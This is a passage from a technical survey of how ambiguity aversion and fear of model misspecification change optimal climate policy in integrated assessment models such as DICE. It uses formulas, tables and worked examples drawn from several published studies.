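where p̄ is the experts' average probability. With a loss of 20 percent and μ = 10, k is about 2, so the distortion is roughly equal to the variance. In the DICE run with ρ = 1 and μ = 10, the average probability of collapse under the best policy is 6.2 percent and the distorted probability is 7.2 percent. The gap of one point corresponds to a standard deviation across experts of about 10 points. The experts disagree dramatically about a world that is 6 degrees warmer, but the planner never lets the world get that warm, with or without ambiguity aversion.

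The same approximation shows how fast the effect grows with the size of the loss. In the two-period model with logarithmic utility, the catastrophe costs the planner p̂ times ℓ, where ℓ = −ln(1 − L). Since k = (μ − 1)ℓ, ambiguity aversion adds

$$\frac{\mu-1}{2}\,\ell^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

to that cost. For a given amount of disagreement, the addition grows with the square of ℓ. Berger and colleagues tested different losses in DICE by raising μ from 0 to 10 at a risk aversion of 4.

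| Loss if the circulation collapses | Fall in cumulative emissions as μ rises from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| 10% of GDP | 1.3% |
| 20% of GDP | 8.1% |
| 30% of GDP | 19.8% |

Tripling the loss makes the effect 15 times as large, a little more than the formula predicts. These runs again start from μ = 0. For a loss of 20 percent, starting from the neutral planner instead would leave a fall of about 5 percent.

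Other assumptions make less difference than the economic loss from a collapse, for which the figure is speculative. With that loss back at 20 percent, the fall in emissions is 2.4 percent if the climate sensitivity is 1.5 degrees and 9.6 percent if it is 4.5 degrees. It is 3.3 percent if the planner discounts future utility at 3 percent a year and 10.3 percent if she discounts it at 0.1 percent.

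### A tipping point at an unknown temperature

The planner in Lemoine and Traeger's version of DICE does not have to wait until 2100 to learn something. Each year she sees whether the climate has tipped. If it has not, she knows that every temperature reached so far is safe. She considers all temperatures between the current maximum T_t and an upper bound T̄ equally likely to be the threshold, so the probability of tipping in the coming year is

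$$h_t = \frac{T_{t+1}-T_t}{\bar T - T_t}$$

as long as the temperature is rising and stays below the bound. In the main runs T̄ is 4.27 degrees. If the world has warmed by 1 degree and warms by another 0.02 degrees in a year, the hazard is 0.6 percent. If it reaches 3 degrees without tipping, the same 0.02 degrees carries a hazard of 1.6 percent, because the threshold must lie in a shorter remaining range.

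Lemoine and Traeger studied two kinds of tipping point. One strengthens the feedbacks that amplify warming and raises the climate sensitivity from 3 degrees to 4, 5 or 6. The other weakens the natural carbon sinks, so that carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere 25, 50 or 75 percent more slowly. In their 2012 working paper, the best carbon tax for 2015 was about 10 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide without tipping points. For a planner neutral towards ambiguity, the strongest feedback tipping point raised the tax to 13.5 dollars, and the strongest carbon sink tipping point raised it to 14. Peak warming fell from 3.3 degrees to 2.8 with the feedback tipping point and to 3.0 with the carbon sink tipping point.

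They then raised the parameter for ambiguity aversion from 2, which is neutral, to 100, which they call extreme. With the middle version of either tipping point, the optimal tax for 2015 rose by 6 percent. By 2050 the increase was 12 percent for the feedback tipping point and 7 percent for the carbon sink one. The increase for the feedback tipping point grows over the century because stronger feedbacks do more harm when there is already a lot of carbon dioxide in the air. Across the whole range of ambiguity aversion, peak warming changed by less than 0.2 degrees. In the later journal article, *Ambiguous tipping points*, Lemoine and Traeger (2016) also conclude that ambiguity aversion raises the optimal tax, "but only by a small amount".

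The planner's beliefs about the threshold affect the tax more than her aversion to ambiguity does. Lowering the threshold's upper bound to 3 degrees raises the 2015 tax to as much as 16.5 dollars for the strong tipping points, even without ambiguity aversion. A government using this model would therefore gain more from better evidence about where the threshold lies than from deciding how averse to ambiguity it should be.

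### Unknown climate sensitivity and learning

Jensen and Traeger (2022), in *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, a preliminary draft, make the climate sensitivity itself ambiguous. The planner starts with a normal distribution for it that has a mean of 3 degrees and a variance of 3. Every year she observes the temperature and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Random weather makes each observation a poor guide. If σ_t² is the variance of her belief, σ_T² the variance of the yearly fluctuations, and χ_t the effect of one extra degree of climate sensitivity on next year's temperature, then

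$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{t+1}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2} + \frac{\chi_t^2}{\sigma_T^2}$$

The decision maker becomes more certain every year, and she learns faster when there is more carbon in the atmosphere, because χ_t is then larger. In principle, this gives her a reason to emit more so that she learns sooner. Jensen and Traeger think the incentive is weak, because the extra carbon would provide little extra information and would do the most damage if climate sensitivity turned out to be high.

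With the standard DICE damages, raising the coefficient of relative ambiguity aversion from 0 to 80 adds less than $4 to the social cost of carbon in 2015. Abatement and investment paths up to 2050 are almost the same at all levels of aversion.

Jensen and Traeger attribute this partly to the fact that later planners can respond. If the climate turns out to be very sensitive, people will notice and cut emissions faster, so the bad case is less bad than it would be on a fixed emissions path. They found much larger effects far from the optimal policy. When the carbon stock is very high and the planner is still very unsure about climate sensitivity, ambiguity aversion raises the social cost of carbon by almost 150 percent. They think this explains why studies of fixed emissions paths can report large ambiguity premiums.

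The relevant number, small or large, then depends on how one expects future governments to react to bad news. Jensen and Traeger accept that today's policymakers should set a higher carbon tax if later ones will not react. But they find it questionable to tax people more now on the grounds that better-informed successors will fail to act. Given the record of several decades of climate negotiations, a planner might reasonably find this less questionable than they do.

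Their decision criterion also keeps the effect small, for a reason that has little to do with the climate. It is a version of the smooth ambiguity model that the planner applies again each year:

$$V_t = \max\left\{u_t + \beta f^{-1}\!\left[\int f\big(E[V_{t+1}\mid s]\big)\,d\Pi_t(s)\right]\right\}$$

Here s is the climate sensitivity, Π_t is her current belief about it, and f is the concave function that expresses ambiguity aversion. The function applies to expected welfare as she will assess it next year. That assessment depends on s only through next year's temperature and what she learns from it, and she will learn little from one year of data. Suppose a year's observation closes 2 percent of the gap between her estimate and the truth, on average. If she now expects 3 degrees and the truth is 6, she will expect 3.06 degrees next year. If the truth is 3, she will still expect 3. Her assessment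 will be nearly the same in both cases, so f has hardly any spread to penalise.

Berger and colleagues' planner, by contrast, compares the complete futures that the experts predict in one step. The effect in Jensen and Traeger's study is therefore small partly because their model divides the ambiguity into yearly portions. They had a good reason to choose the yearly criterion, since it makes the planner's choices consistent over time, which simpler versions do not guarantee. But a result obtained with it does not show that a planner who considers the whole disagreement at once would also be nearly indifferent to it.

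Their normal distribution also assigns less probability to very high climate sensitivities than most published estimates do. They note that a fat tail could increase the premium for ambiguity. Robust-control models, which amount to much stronger ambiguity aversion, produce larger premiums even when the planner can adjust her policy.

### Giving climate sceptics some weight

Every expert or model in the studies discussed so far predicts that emissions will warm the planet. Rezai and van der Ploeg (2017), in *Climate Economics for the Age of President Trump*, asked what a planner should do if she gives some weight to people who deny this. They added a second climate model to DICE in which temperature peaks at 1.3 degrees regardless of emissions.

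Their starting point is a version of Pascal's wager with two options. The payoffs are percentages of world GDP in 2015.

| | Tax carbon | Do not tax carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream science is right | 17 | 0 |
| The sceptics are right | 34 | 41 |

If π is the probability that the sceptics are right, an expected-utility planner taxes carbon when 17(1 − π) + 34π is greater than 41π, which is true for any π below 17/24, or about 71 percent. She does not need ambiguity aversion to favour the tax, because a needless tax does much less harm than unchecked warming.

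A planner who can choose any level of tax also changes her policy only a little. *The agnostic's response to climate deniers* (van der Ploeg and Rezai, 2019) finds that, with Nordhaus-style discounting, giving the sceptics a 10 percent chance of being right lowers the best carbon price for 2020 from 21 to 19 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. With the lower discount rates that the economist Nicholas Stern favours, the price falls from 91 to 84 dollars, according to the working-paper version (van der Ploeg and Rezai, 2018). Peak warming rises by 0.1 degrees, according to a column about the study on the economics site VoxEU.

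Ambiguity aversion reduces the sceptics' influence on policy, because welfare is lower if mainstream science is right. In the 2017 presentation, Rezai and van der Ploeg use an ambiguity aversion of 60, which they describe as a typical macroeconomic estimate. If the planner thinks the sceptics have a 61 percent chance of being right, this level of aversion lowers peak warming from 4.5 to 4.3 degrees. For comparison, peak warming is 3.4 degrees if the planner ignores the sceptics and chooses the best policy, and 7 degrees if she does nothing and mainstream science is right.

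Much higher values have a large effect. An aversion of 800 turns a 50 percent probability for the sceptics into an adjusted weight of 20 percent. With an aversion of A, the adjusted weight π* satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{W_S}{W_D}\right)^{A}$$

where W_S is welfare if mainstream science is right and W_D is welfare if the sceptics are. Going from 50 to 20 percent at A = 800 implies that W_D is only about 0.17 percent higher than W_S. With such a small difference, an aversion of 60 moves a weight of 61 percent only to between 58 and 59 percent. But percentage differences in welfare depend on how the economist scales utility, so an aversion of 60 in one study may be much stronger or weaker than an aversion of 60 in another.

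### Changing the decision criterion

Changing the decision criterion can matter more than adjusting the parameter within one. Rezai and van der Ploeg compared the policies that are best under four climate models: those in the integrated assessment models DICE, FUND and PAGE, and the sceptics' model. The DICE policy has the best worst-case welfare, and it starts with a carbon price of 76 dollars per tonne of carbon (about 21 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide). The PAGE policy has the smallest maximum regret, and it starts at 47 dollars per tonne of carbon (about 13 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide). Both criteria are meant to protect against picking the wrong model, but the first leads to a starting price about 60 percent higher than the second.

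*Selection of Climate Policies under the Uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report of the IPCC* (Drouet, Bosetti and Tavoni, 2015) ranked carbon budgets, which are limits on total emissions, under different decision criteria. According to Berger and colleagues, the study uses the IPCC's assessment to separate model uncertainty from risk in mitigation costs, the climate's response and economic damages. It found that the attitude to uncertainty mattered as much as the discount rate. Budgets compatible with limiting warming to 2 degrees ranked best under some criteria and parameter values, but not under expected utility.

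This result looks much stronger than the others, but it comes from a different kind of exercise. Some of the criteria are far more cautious than moderate smooth ambiguity aversion. The planner also chooses from a list of fixed budgets and cannot tighten her policy later if the news is bad, which, by Jensen and Traeger's argument, should make the effect larger.

The table gives the main results. The studies report different quantities and measure ambiguity aversion on different scales, so comparing the last two columns within a row is safer than comparing rows.

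| Study | Source of ambiguity | Damages | Effect of risk | Effect of ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues | Probability that the Atlantic circulation collapses | DICE damages, plus 20% of GDP after a collapse | Cumulative emissions 13.4% lower | Emissions a further 4% lower, social cost of carbon 3% higher (ρ = 1, μ from 1 to 10) |
| Lemoine and Traeger, 2012 version | Temperature at which the climate tips | DICE damages, with more warming or longer-lived carbon dioxide after tipping | Carbon tax in 2015 up to about 40% higher | Tax a further 6% higher in 2015 and 7% to 12% higher in 2050 |
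| Jensen and Traeger | Climate sensitivity, with learning | DICE damages | Covered in a companion paper | Social cost of carbon in 2015 less than $4 higher |
| Rezai and van der Ploeg | Whether emissions warm the climate | DICE damages | A one-in-three chance that sceptics are right raises peak warming by less than 0.5°C | Peak warming of 4.3°C instead of 4.5°C if sceptics have a 61% chance of being right |
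| Drouet and colleagues | Mitigation costs, climate response and damages | Continuous damages, with no separate catastrophe | Expected utility does not favour budgets compatible with 2°C | Some other criteria do favour them |

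## What do models find when the planner fears that every model is wrong?

Most of the planners described so far assume that one of their models is right, but do not know which. Berger and Marinacci use the term misspecification for the possibility that the true model is not among those the planner has listed. She cannot put a weight on a model that nobody has written down, so economists who study the fear of misspecification usually turn to robust control, a method that Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted from engineering. Berger and Marinacci name Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas (2012) among those who brought it to climate economics.

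### Multiplier preferences

A robust planner starts from a reference model, which is her best guess. It gives outcome i the probability p_i, and the outcome has utility U_i. She then imagines an opponent who wants her policy to turn out badly and can replace the probabilities p with other probabilities q. If he could do this freely, he would put all the probability on the worst outcome. He therefore pays a penalty that grows with the distance between q and p, which economists usually measure by relative entropy:

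$$R(q,p) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Relative entropy is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is small if data generated by q would look much like data generated by p. The planner values her policy at

$$\min_q\left[\sum_i q_i U_i + \theta\,R(q,p)\right]$$

and picks the policy for which this value is highest. These are multiplier preferences. The number θ is the price of distortion, so a lower θ means more fear, and an infinite θ gives expected utility. Economists often choose θ by asking how easily data could tell q from p.

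To find the opponent's choice, set the derivative with respect to each q_i equal to a constant λ, the Lagrange multiplier that keeps the probabilities adding up to one:

$$U_i + \theta\left(\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} + 1\right) = \lambda$$

The logarithm of q_i/p_i is therefore a constant minus U_i/θ, which means that

$$q_i = \frac{p_i\,e^{-U_i/\theta}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{-U_j/\theta}}$$

This is exponential tilting, in which the opponent raises the probability of bad outcomes and lowers that of good ones, and the shift grows exponentially with the difference in utility. Substituting the tilted probabilities q into the objective gives the policy's value, −θ ln Σ p_i e^(−U_i/θ).

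Suppose the reference model gives a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that lowers utility by one unit. Tilting multiplies the odds of the catastrophe by e^(1/θ), so its probability becomes 12.5 percent at θ = 1, 28 percent at θ = 0.5 and 74 percent at θ = 0.25. Like the adjusted weights in the smooth ambiguity model, these numbers are not the planner's beliefs and apply only to small changes in policy. For the policy as a whole, the distorted probability at θ = 1 is 8.2 percent, which is lower because the opponent incurs a penalty for his distortions.

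This protection covers catastrophes that are much more likely than the reference model implies, but not catastrophes that the model rules out. If the model gives an outcome probability zero, tilting leaves it at zero.

In a dynamic model, the planner plays a game against her opponent, who can distort the probabilities at every moment. *An integral transformation approach to differential games* (2025) sets up such a game for a global planner who is unsure only about climate damages. The opponent sees her policy first and then picks the damage model under which that policy does worst. The paper uses a measure of distance between models other than relative entropy, but its results extend to relative entropy.

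Multiplier preferences can also be read as ordinary risk aversion. If utility is the logarithm of consumption C, then e^(−U/θ) equals C^(−1/θ), and the planner ranks risky prospects exactly as someone with a relative risk aversion of 1 + 1/θ would. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *How Should Climate Change Uncertainty Impact Social Valuation and Policy?*, show that the equivalence also holds in dynamic models in which risk aversion is separate from the willingness to shift consumption between periods. They prefer the robustness reading because it doesn't require the planner to be certain of her probabilities. But someone who thinks the planner knows the probabilities and is just very averse to risk can accept the same policies, so the planner's choices alone cannot settle which reading is right.

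### Doubt about the weights and doubt about the models

The same opponent can attack the weights on a list of models and leave the models themselves alone. If the planner gives model m the weight p_m and he replaces it with w_m, her value is

$$\min_w\left[\sum_m w_m\,EU_m + \theta\sum_m w_m\ln\frac{w_m}{p_m}\right] = -\theta\ln\sum_m p_m\,e^{-EU_m/\theta}$$

This criterion ranks policies in the same order as the smooth ambiguity model with φ(x) = −e^(−x/θ), and the opponent's weights are the adjusted weights from the first section. Hansen (2026) points out in *Robust Policy Assessment and Intertemporal Valuation* that the two criteria agree for different reasons. In the smooth model, the planner trusts her weights but dislikes the spread of expected utilities, while here she distrusts the weights themselves.

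Hansen keeps this doubt separate from the fear of misspecification by imposing two penalties on the opponent, one for changing the weights and one for changing the probabilities inside each model. The two experts from the first section, who put the probability of a catastrophe at 5 and 45 percent, illustrate the difference. Suppose again that the catastrophe lowers utility by one unit, and set each penalty to 1 when it applies. The table gives the tilted probability of catastrophe for these two experts and for a case in which both say 25 percent.

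| What the planner doubts | Experts say 5% and 45% | Both experts say 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% |
| The weights on the experts | 28.9% | 25% |
| Each expert's own probability | 40.7% | 47.5% |
| Both, with equal penalties | 47.5% | 47.5% |

A planner who doubts only the weights on the experts reacts only when they disagree, but one who doubts the experts' own probabilities is cautious even when they agree, because they could all be wrong. In this example, disagreement makes her slightly less cautious, since the opponent can shift a probability less when it is already high or very low.

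In the last row, the planner has both doubts, and the two columns are the same. When the penalties are equal, the total penalty depends only on how far the opponent moves the joint distribution over experts and outcomes. The planner gets the same value as if she merged the experts into a single reference model and feared that it was misspecified. As under expected utility, disagreement between the experts has no separate effect. It has one only if the planner distrusts the weights more or less than she distrusts the models. A study that reports a large effect of "uncertainty" in a robust-control model may therefore not have measured any effect of expert disagreement.

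### Why more fear can mean less prevention

Robustness sounds like a reason for precaution, but past a certain point it can have the opposite effect. Let p(a) be the reference probability of a catastrophe when the planner spends a on prevention, and ℓ the utility it would cost. Her value is the cost of prevention, counted as a loss, minus θ ln(1 + p(e^(ℓ/θ) − 1)). For an expected-utility planner, reducing p by a small amount is worth ℓ times that amount. Differentiating shows that the robust planner multiplies this benefit by

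$$M = \frac{\theta\,(e^{\ell/\theta}-1)}{\ell\,\big[1 + p\,(e^{\ell/\theta}-1)\big]}$$

Like Lemoine and Traeger's multiplier for the tipping hazard, M is above one when the catastrophe is unlikely and below one when it is likely. With ℓ and θ both equal to 1, it is 1.58 at a probability of 5 percent and passes one at about 42 percent. For a given probability, the multiplier first rises and then falls as the planner becomes more afraid:

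| Penalty θ (with ℓ = 1) | Tilted probability of catastrophe, from 5% | Multiplier on the benefit of prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 5% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 74% | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 2.0 |
| 0.025 | Almost 100% | 0.5 |

At the bottom of the table, the opponent makes the catastrophe practically certain whatever the planner does, so she has little reason to pay for prevention. Extreme ambiguity aversion over a list of experts is different, because a maxmin planner goes by the most pessimistic expert, who may still think that prevention works. A planner with an extreme fear of misspecification plans for the worst outcome the reference model allows, however unlikely, and prevention helps only if it makes that outcome impossible or less harmful. *Robust Abatement Policy with Uncertainty About Environmental Disasters* (Niu and Zou, 2024) studies disasters, which are a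 natural setting for this problem.

### A damage curve that shows itself late

In *Climate Change Uncertainty Spillover in the Macroeconomy*, Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2021) include several kinds of uncertainty in one climate model. They combine nine models of how emissions raise the amount of carbon in the atmosphere with 16 models of how that carbon raises the temperature, which gives 144 estimates of the warming caused by a tonne of emissions. The planner starts with equal weights on all 144, and her opponent can change the weights.

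The third source of uncertainty is economic damage. The planner considers 20 damage curves, which are identical at low temperatures and separate once warming passes a threshold. She does not know where the threshold is, but in the main runs it lies between 1.5 and 2 degrees. The chance of reaching it in a given year is about 2 percent at 1.6 degrees, 8 percent at 1.7, 18 percent at 1.8 and a third at 1.9. When warming reaches the threshold, she immediately learns which curve is true. With the published parameters and a threshold at 2 degrees, 3 degrees of warming would reduce output by about 2 percent on the gentlest curve and 17 percent on the steepest. With a threshold at 1.5 degrees, the same warming would reduce output by about a third on the steepest curve. The opponent can distort both the chance of reaching the threshold and the probabilities of the curves.

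The model with the late threshold makes the pessimistic assumption that data from a cooler world are useless for predicting damages in a hotter one. Rudik's *Optimal Climate Policy When Damages Are Unknown* (2020) also combines learning about damages with the fear of misspecification. But according to Barnett and colleagues, Rudik's planner uses Bayes' rule to estimate the damage parameters from the relation between temperature and economic growth, so her knowledge improves as the data come in. Which assumption is better depends on whether moderate warming reveals much about severe warming.

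The planner cuts emissions before she learns the true damage curve. At the middle setting of her fear, a penalty of 1 in the study's units, her emissions before the threshold are about 20 percent lower than those of a planner who trusts the baseline probabilities. At any given temperature before the threshold, the social cost of carbon is 20 to 30 percent higher. After she learns the true curve, she raises emissions only if it is one of the few mildest. For most of the other curves, her emissions stay low.

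To measure how much each doubt contributes to the social cost of carbon, Barnett and colleagues then held the emissions policy fixed and let the opponent distort one part of the model at a time. Doubt about temperature adds much more than doubt about the carbon cycle, and both contributions stay about constant. The contribution from doubt about damages grows as the world warms, from less than half of the total at first to more than half by 1.5 degrees. These shares are for a cautious emissions path that takes 50 to 75 years to reach 1.5 degrees. Barnett and colleagues note that the shares could be very different under business as usual.

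Barnett and colleagues judge whether the planner's fear is reasonable by how far the opponent moves the probabilities. For the 144 climate models, the tilted weights raise average warming by about 0.26 degrees per trillion tonnes of carbon, from a baseline of 1.86. They regard this shift as reasonable because the weights stay spread out instead of piling up on the hottest models. They also accept the tilted odds of the damage curves at penalties of 5 and 1, but call the odds at 0.3 arguably extreme.

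The planner's caution looks more extreme when it is expressed as risk aversion. Barnett and colleagues calculate that a penalty of 5 corresponds to a relative risk aversion of 21, which they describe as large but not unusual in finance. With their discount rate of 1 percent, risk aversion equals 1 + 1/(0.01 × θ), where θ is the penalty, so the penalty of 1 used for their main results corresponds to a risk aversion of 101. The tilted climate probabilities do look moderate, and they do not apply this fear to ordinary economic fluctuations, where the distortions would be much larger. But anyone this cautious about the climate should be able to explain why she isn't equally cautious about everything else.

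Their model also makes it easy to cut emissions, because the planner can use less energy without paying a separate abatement cost. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this as a flaw. They present the exercise as quantitative storytelling and warn against using its numbers as official values for the social cost of carbon.

A second version of the model adds abatement costs and two technological breakthroughs. The first halves the cost of abatement and the emissions needed per unit of output, and the second makes the economy carbon-neutral. Each takes 20 years to arrive on average, and the planner cannot speed them up. Her main fear is now that the first breakthrough will come late. At a penalty of 5, the opponent lowers the probability that it has arrived by about a quarter, and at 2.5 by about 70 percent. He changes the probabilities of the second breakthrough and of the damage threshold much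 less. The prospect of clean technology also makes the planner less cautious than in the first version.

### Research into clean technology

In the 2023 paper, the planner can invest in research to bring forward the breakthrough that ends the need for fossil fuels. Research adds to a stock of knowledge, and the chance of a breakthrough each year is proportional to that stock. Without additional research, the expected date of the breakthrough is 2100. The opponent can distort the climate, the damages, the productivity of ordinary capital, and the chance of a breakthrough.

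The table gives the planner's first choices for two assumptions about how much output the world would lose if it stopped all emissions with today's technology. Penalties of 0.15 and 0.075 correspond to risk aversions of 7.7 and 14.3. Both represent far less fear than the main 2021 setting, which would be 0.01 in these units. Emissions are in billions of tonnes of carbon a year.

| Penalty θ | Research, share of output (50% loss) | Emissions (50% loss) | Research, share of output (10% loss) | Emissions (10% loss) |
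|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no fear) | 0.97% | 9.14 | 0.44% | 8.18 |
| 0.15 | 1.85% | 8.86 | 0.94% | 7.43 |
| 0.075 | 3.52% | 8.44 | 1.20% | 6.75 |

Barnett and colleagues' main case assumes a 50 percent loss. In that case, a moderate fear of misspecification nearly doubles research spending but lowers emissions by only 3 percent. With a loss of 10 percent or less, the more common assumption in models that follow Nordhaus, emissions respond about three times as strongly. How a cautious planner divides effort between research and abatement therefore depends heavily on the cost of giving up fossil fuels before the breakthrough.

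Doubt about technology accounts for most of the effect. When it is the only doubt, the social value of research is 6 percent lower than with all four doubts, and the social cost of global warming is 9 percent lower. With any one of the other three doubts alone, these values are roughly 25 to 40 percent lower than with all four. Doubt about the climate models matters little at these settings, because the opponent raises average warming per trillion tonnes of carbon only from 1.86 degrees to 1.91 or 1.94.

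It may seem odd that a planner invests more in research when she has less confidence in it. A simplified version of the problem shows how this can happen. Suppose that a discovery would raise the logarithm of consumption permanently by G, that it happens with probability R per year, and that the planner discounts the future at rate δ. Let D be her gain in welfare at the moment of discovery. D is smaller than G, because she was already counting on a discovery some day, and the difference G − D is the value of that prospect. Like the return on any asset, δ times this value has to equal the gain she expects each year:

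$$\delta\,(G-D) = \theta R\left(1-e^{-D/\theta}\right)$$

The right-hand side already includes the opponent's distortion, which multiplies the yearly chance of discovery by e^(−D/θ). Differentiating with respect to R gives the value of a little more knowledge:

$$\frac{\theta\left(1-e^{-D/\theta}\right)}{\delta + R\,e^{-D/\theta}}$$

Fear affects both parts of this fraction. A low θ caps the numerator, which makes research less attractive. But fear also shrinks the denominator, because knowledge that speeds up a discovery is useful only until the discovery happens, and a planner who fears a long wait expects to need it for longer. The results below use δ = 1 percent, R = 2 percent and G = 0.3 (a 35 percent rise in consumption).

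| Penalty θ | Tilted yearly chance of discovery | Value of more research, relative to no fear |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 2% | 1.0 |
| 0.15 | 0.85% | 1.4 |
| 0.075 | 0.22% | 1.6 |
| 0.03 | Below 0.001% | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | Practically zero | 0.3 |

Barnett and colleagues found the same reversal in their full model. When they made the planner afraid enough, research fell to almost nothing, because she acted as if a discovery were very unlikely within any period she cared about. They think the plausible range is the one in which fear increases research.

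This result differs from the example of programme B in the second section, where disagreement about whether a remedy works reduced its value. Barnett and colleagues assume that research eventually succeeds, so their planner is uncertain only about the timing, and more research always shortens the expected wait. If some experts thought the technology was impossible, more research would do nothing in those experts' models, and ambiguity aversion could lower the value of research, as it did for programme B.

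Ordinary economic assumptions matter about as much as the planner's fear of misspecification. Raising the discount rate from 1 to 2 percent cuts the social value of research roughly in half and the social cost of global warming by about 45 percent. A greater willingness to shift consumption between periods nearly triples research spending, from 0.97 to 2.8 percent of output, even for a planner without that fear.

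*Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, keeps the main conclusion that stronger concerns about a large but remote advance in clean energy lead to more research over a range of settings. Hansen has described a better way to divide the effect among the four doubts. The 2023 comparison activates one doubt at a time, and the separate effects do not add up to the total because the doubts interact. A Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the effect of adding each doubt over every possible order of adding them, so the shares add up to the total.

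## Why is the effect large only when damages can be catastrophic?

Most models that solve for the best policy find that smooth ambiguity aversion changes it by a few percent. Millner, Dietz and Heal found both a tiny effect and a very large one in DICE, depending on the damage function. Their experiment first appeared in a 2010 working paper. *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (2012), the published version, kept the design but dropped one of the emissions paths and added a second discount rate.

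### Valuing fixed emissions paths

The planner in this experiment compares emissions paths that Millner and colleagues took from Nordhaus, rather than choosing emissions herself. One path is business as usual, and the main alternative is meant to keep atmospheric carbon dioxide below 560 parts per million (ppm), twice the pre-industrial level. The working paper also includes a stricter path for 420 ppm. On every path, people save 22 percent of output, and the calculation runs for about 200 years from 2005.

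The targets are nominal. Nordhaus computed each path's control rates by running DICE with damages set to zero below the target and rising very sharply above it. With a different damage function or climate sensitivity, the same control rates can miss the target.

The uncertainty comes from the 20 equally weighted distributions of climate sensitivity in the first section. Millner and colleagues cut them all off at 1 and 10 degrees. They needed the lower limit because the simple climate model in DICE stops working below 1 degree.

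The planner's utility from consumption c is c^(1−η)/(1−η). The parameter η, which has a base value of 2, measures both her aversion to risk and her reluctance to shift consumption between periods. She discounts future utility at 0.1 percent a year. Her ambiguity aversion is ξ, which is 0 for an expected-utility planner. Millner and colleagues treat 10 as typical of an ambiguity-averse planner and go up to 50 in some runs.

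Millner and colleagues computed welfare for two extremes instead of modeling learning, which would have required tracking 59 changing quantities that describe the planner's beliefs. In one, the planner finds out after 30 years which distribution is right, and in the other she never learns anything. They argue that any realistic case must lie in between. But she follows the same emissions path in both, so learning is of no practical use to her. A world on the business-as-usual path stays on it even if the climate turns out to be extremely sensitive.

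Millner and colleagues compare two paths by converting the welfare of each into a stationary equivalent, the constant level of consumption per person that would be equally good. They measure the gain from abatement as the percentage by which the abatement path's stationary equivalent exceeds that of business as usual.

### Two damage functions

The base case uses Nordhaus's damage function from the first section, 1/(1 + 0.0028T²). Economists usually calibrate such a curve by estimating the loss at around 2.5 degrees of warming and then extrapolating with a formula that Millner and colleagues call "essentially unsupported by data of any sort". Five degrees is more than the difference between today's temperature and the coldest point of the last ice age, and scientists can only speculate about the effects of that much warming.

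The economist Martin Weitzman thought a loss of 6.5 percent at 5 degrees was remarkably low. He proposed a curve that stays close to Nordhaus's at low temperatures and then rises steeply:

$$\frac{1}{1 + (0.049\,T)^2 + (0.164\,T)^{6.75}}$$

The published article rounds the coefficient to 0.16, but the losses it reports fit 0.164 better. The losses at 6 and 8 degrees in the table follow from the two formulas.

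| Warming | Loss of output, Nordhaus | Loss of output, Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 3.5°C | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 4°C | 4.3% | 9% |
| 5°C | 6.5% | 25% |
| 6°C | 9% | 50% |
| 8°C | 15% | 87% |

These losses include harms that GDP does not measure, such as the destruction of rare habitats, converted into an equivalent loss of output. Nobody could choose between the curves based on the damage from the first 2.5 degrees of warming.

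### What the runs found

The results below are for η = 2 and a discount rate of 0.1 percent. The results with Nordhaus's damages come from the working paper and are for a planner who never learns. The approximate figures with Weitzman's damages come from the published article.

| Path | Damages | Gain with no ambiguity aversion | Gain with ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 ppm | Nordhaus | 0.63% | 0.76% (ξ = 50) |
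| 420 ppm | Nordhaus | 0.09% | 0.25% (ξ = 50) |
| 560 ppm | Weitzman | About 20% | About 45% (ξ = 10) |

With Nordhaus's damages, the gain rises almost linearly with ξ, so at ξ = 10 ambiguity aversion adds only about 0.03 percentage points to the value of the 560 ppm path. With Weitzman's damages, it adds about 25 percentage points. The published article finds the same contrast at a discount rate of 1.5 percent. It also compares ambiguity aversion with η, which economists have argued about for much longer. The two have effects of similar size when damages are steep, but with Nordhaus's damages the effect of ambiguity aversion is negligible compared with that of η.

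Ambiguity aversion still matters less than the choice of damage curve. For a planner with no ambiguity aversion, replacing Nordhaus's curve with Weitzman's raises the gain from 0.63 percent to about 20 percent, roughly thirtyfold. Adding ambiguity aversion by setting ξ to 10 then slightly more than doubles the gain.

These numbers don't measure how much more the planner should abate. Under both damage functions, the 560 ppm path beats business as usual even at ξ = 0, so ambiguity aversion never changes her choice between them. It also doesn't change her choice between the two abatement paths in the working paper. With Nordhaus's damages, the 560 ppm path is 0.54 points better than the 420 ppm path at ξ = 0 and still 0.51 points better at ξ = 50. The large effect is also measured against a world where no one ever reacts to bad news, which is why Jensen and Traeger expect a smaller effect when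 later planners can respond.

### How steep damages drive the models apart

An ambiguity-averse planner dislikes a spread of expected utilities across models. The 20 distributions assign different probabilities to a moderate climate sensitivity, but this hardly matters, because a moderate sensitivity leads to little damage on either curve. On Nordhaus's curve, even their disagreement about the probability of a high sensitivity has little effect on consumption. On Weitzman's, a high sensitivity can destroy much of the world's output, and utility falls ever faster as consumption gets low. The damage curve and the utility function therefore both amplify the disagreement, which widens the spread of expected utilities.

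Suppose that without abatement the world will warm by either 2.5 or 6 degrees, and that two equally credible models put the probability of 6 degrees at 5 and 20 percent. Consumption would be 1 without warming, and the planner has η = 2 and ξ = 10. Her ambiguity premium is the share of consumption she would give up to have both models put the probability of 6 degrees at their average, 12.5 percent.

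| | Nordhaus's damages | Weitzman's damages |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, optimistic model | −1.022 | −1.067 |
| Expected utility, pessimistic model | −1.034 | −1.214 |
| Adjusted weight on the pessimistic model | 53% | 78% |
| Ambiguity premium | 0.02% | 1.9% |

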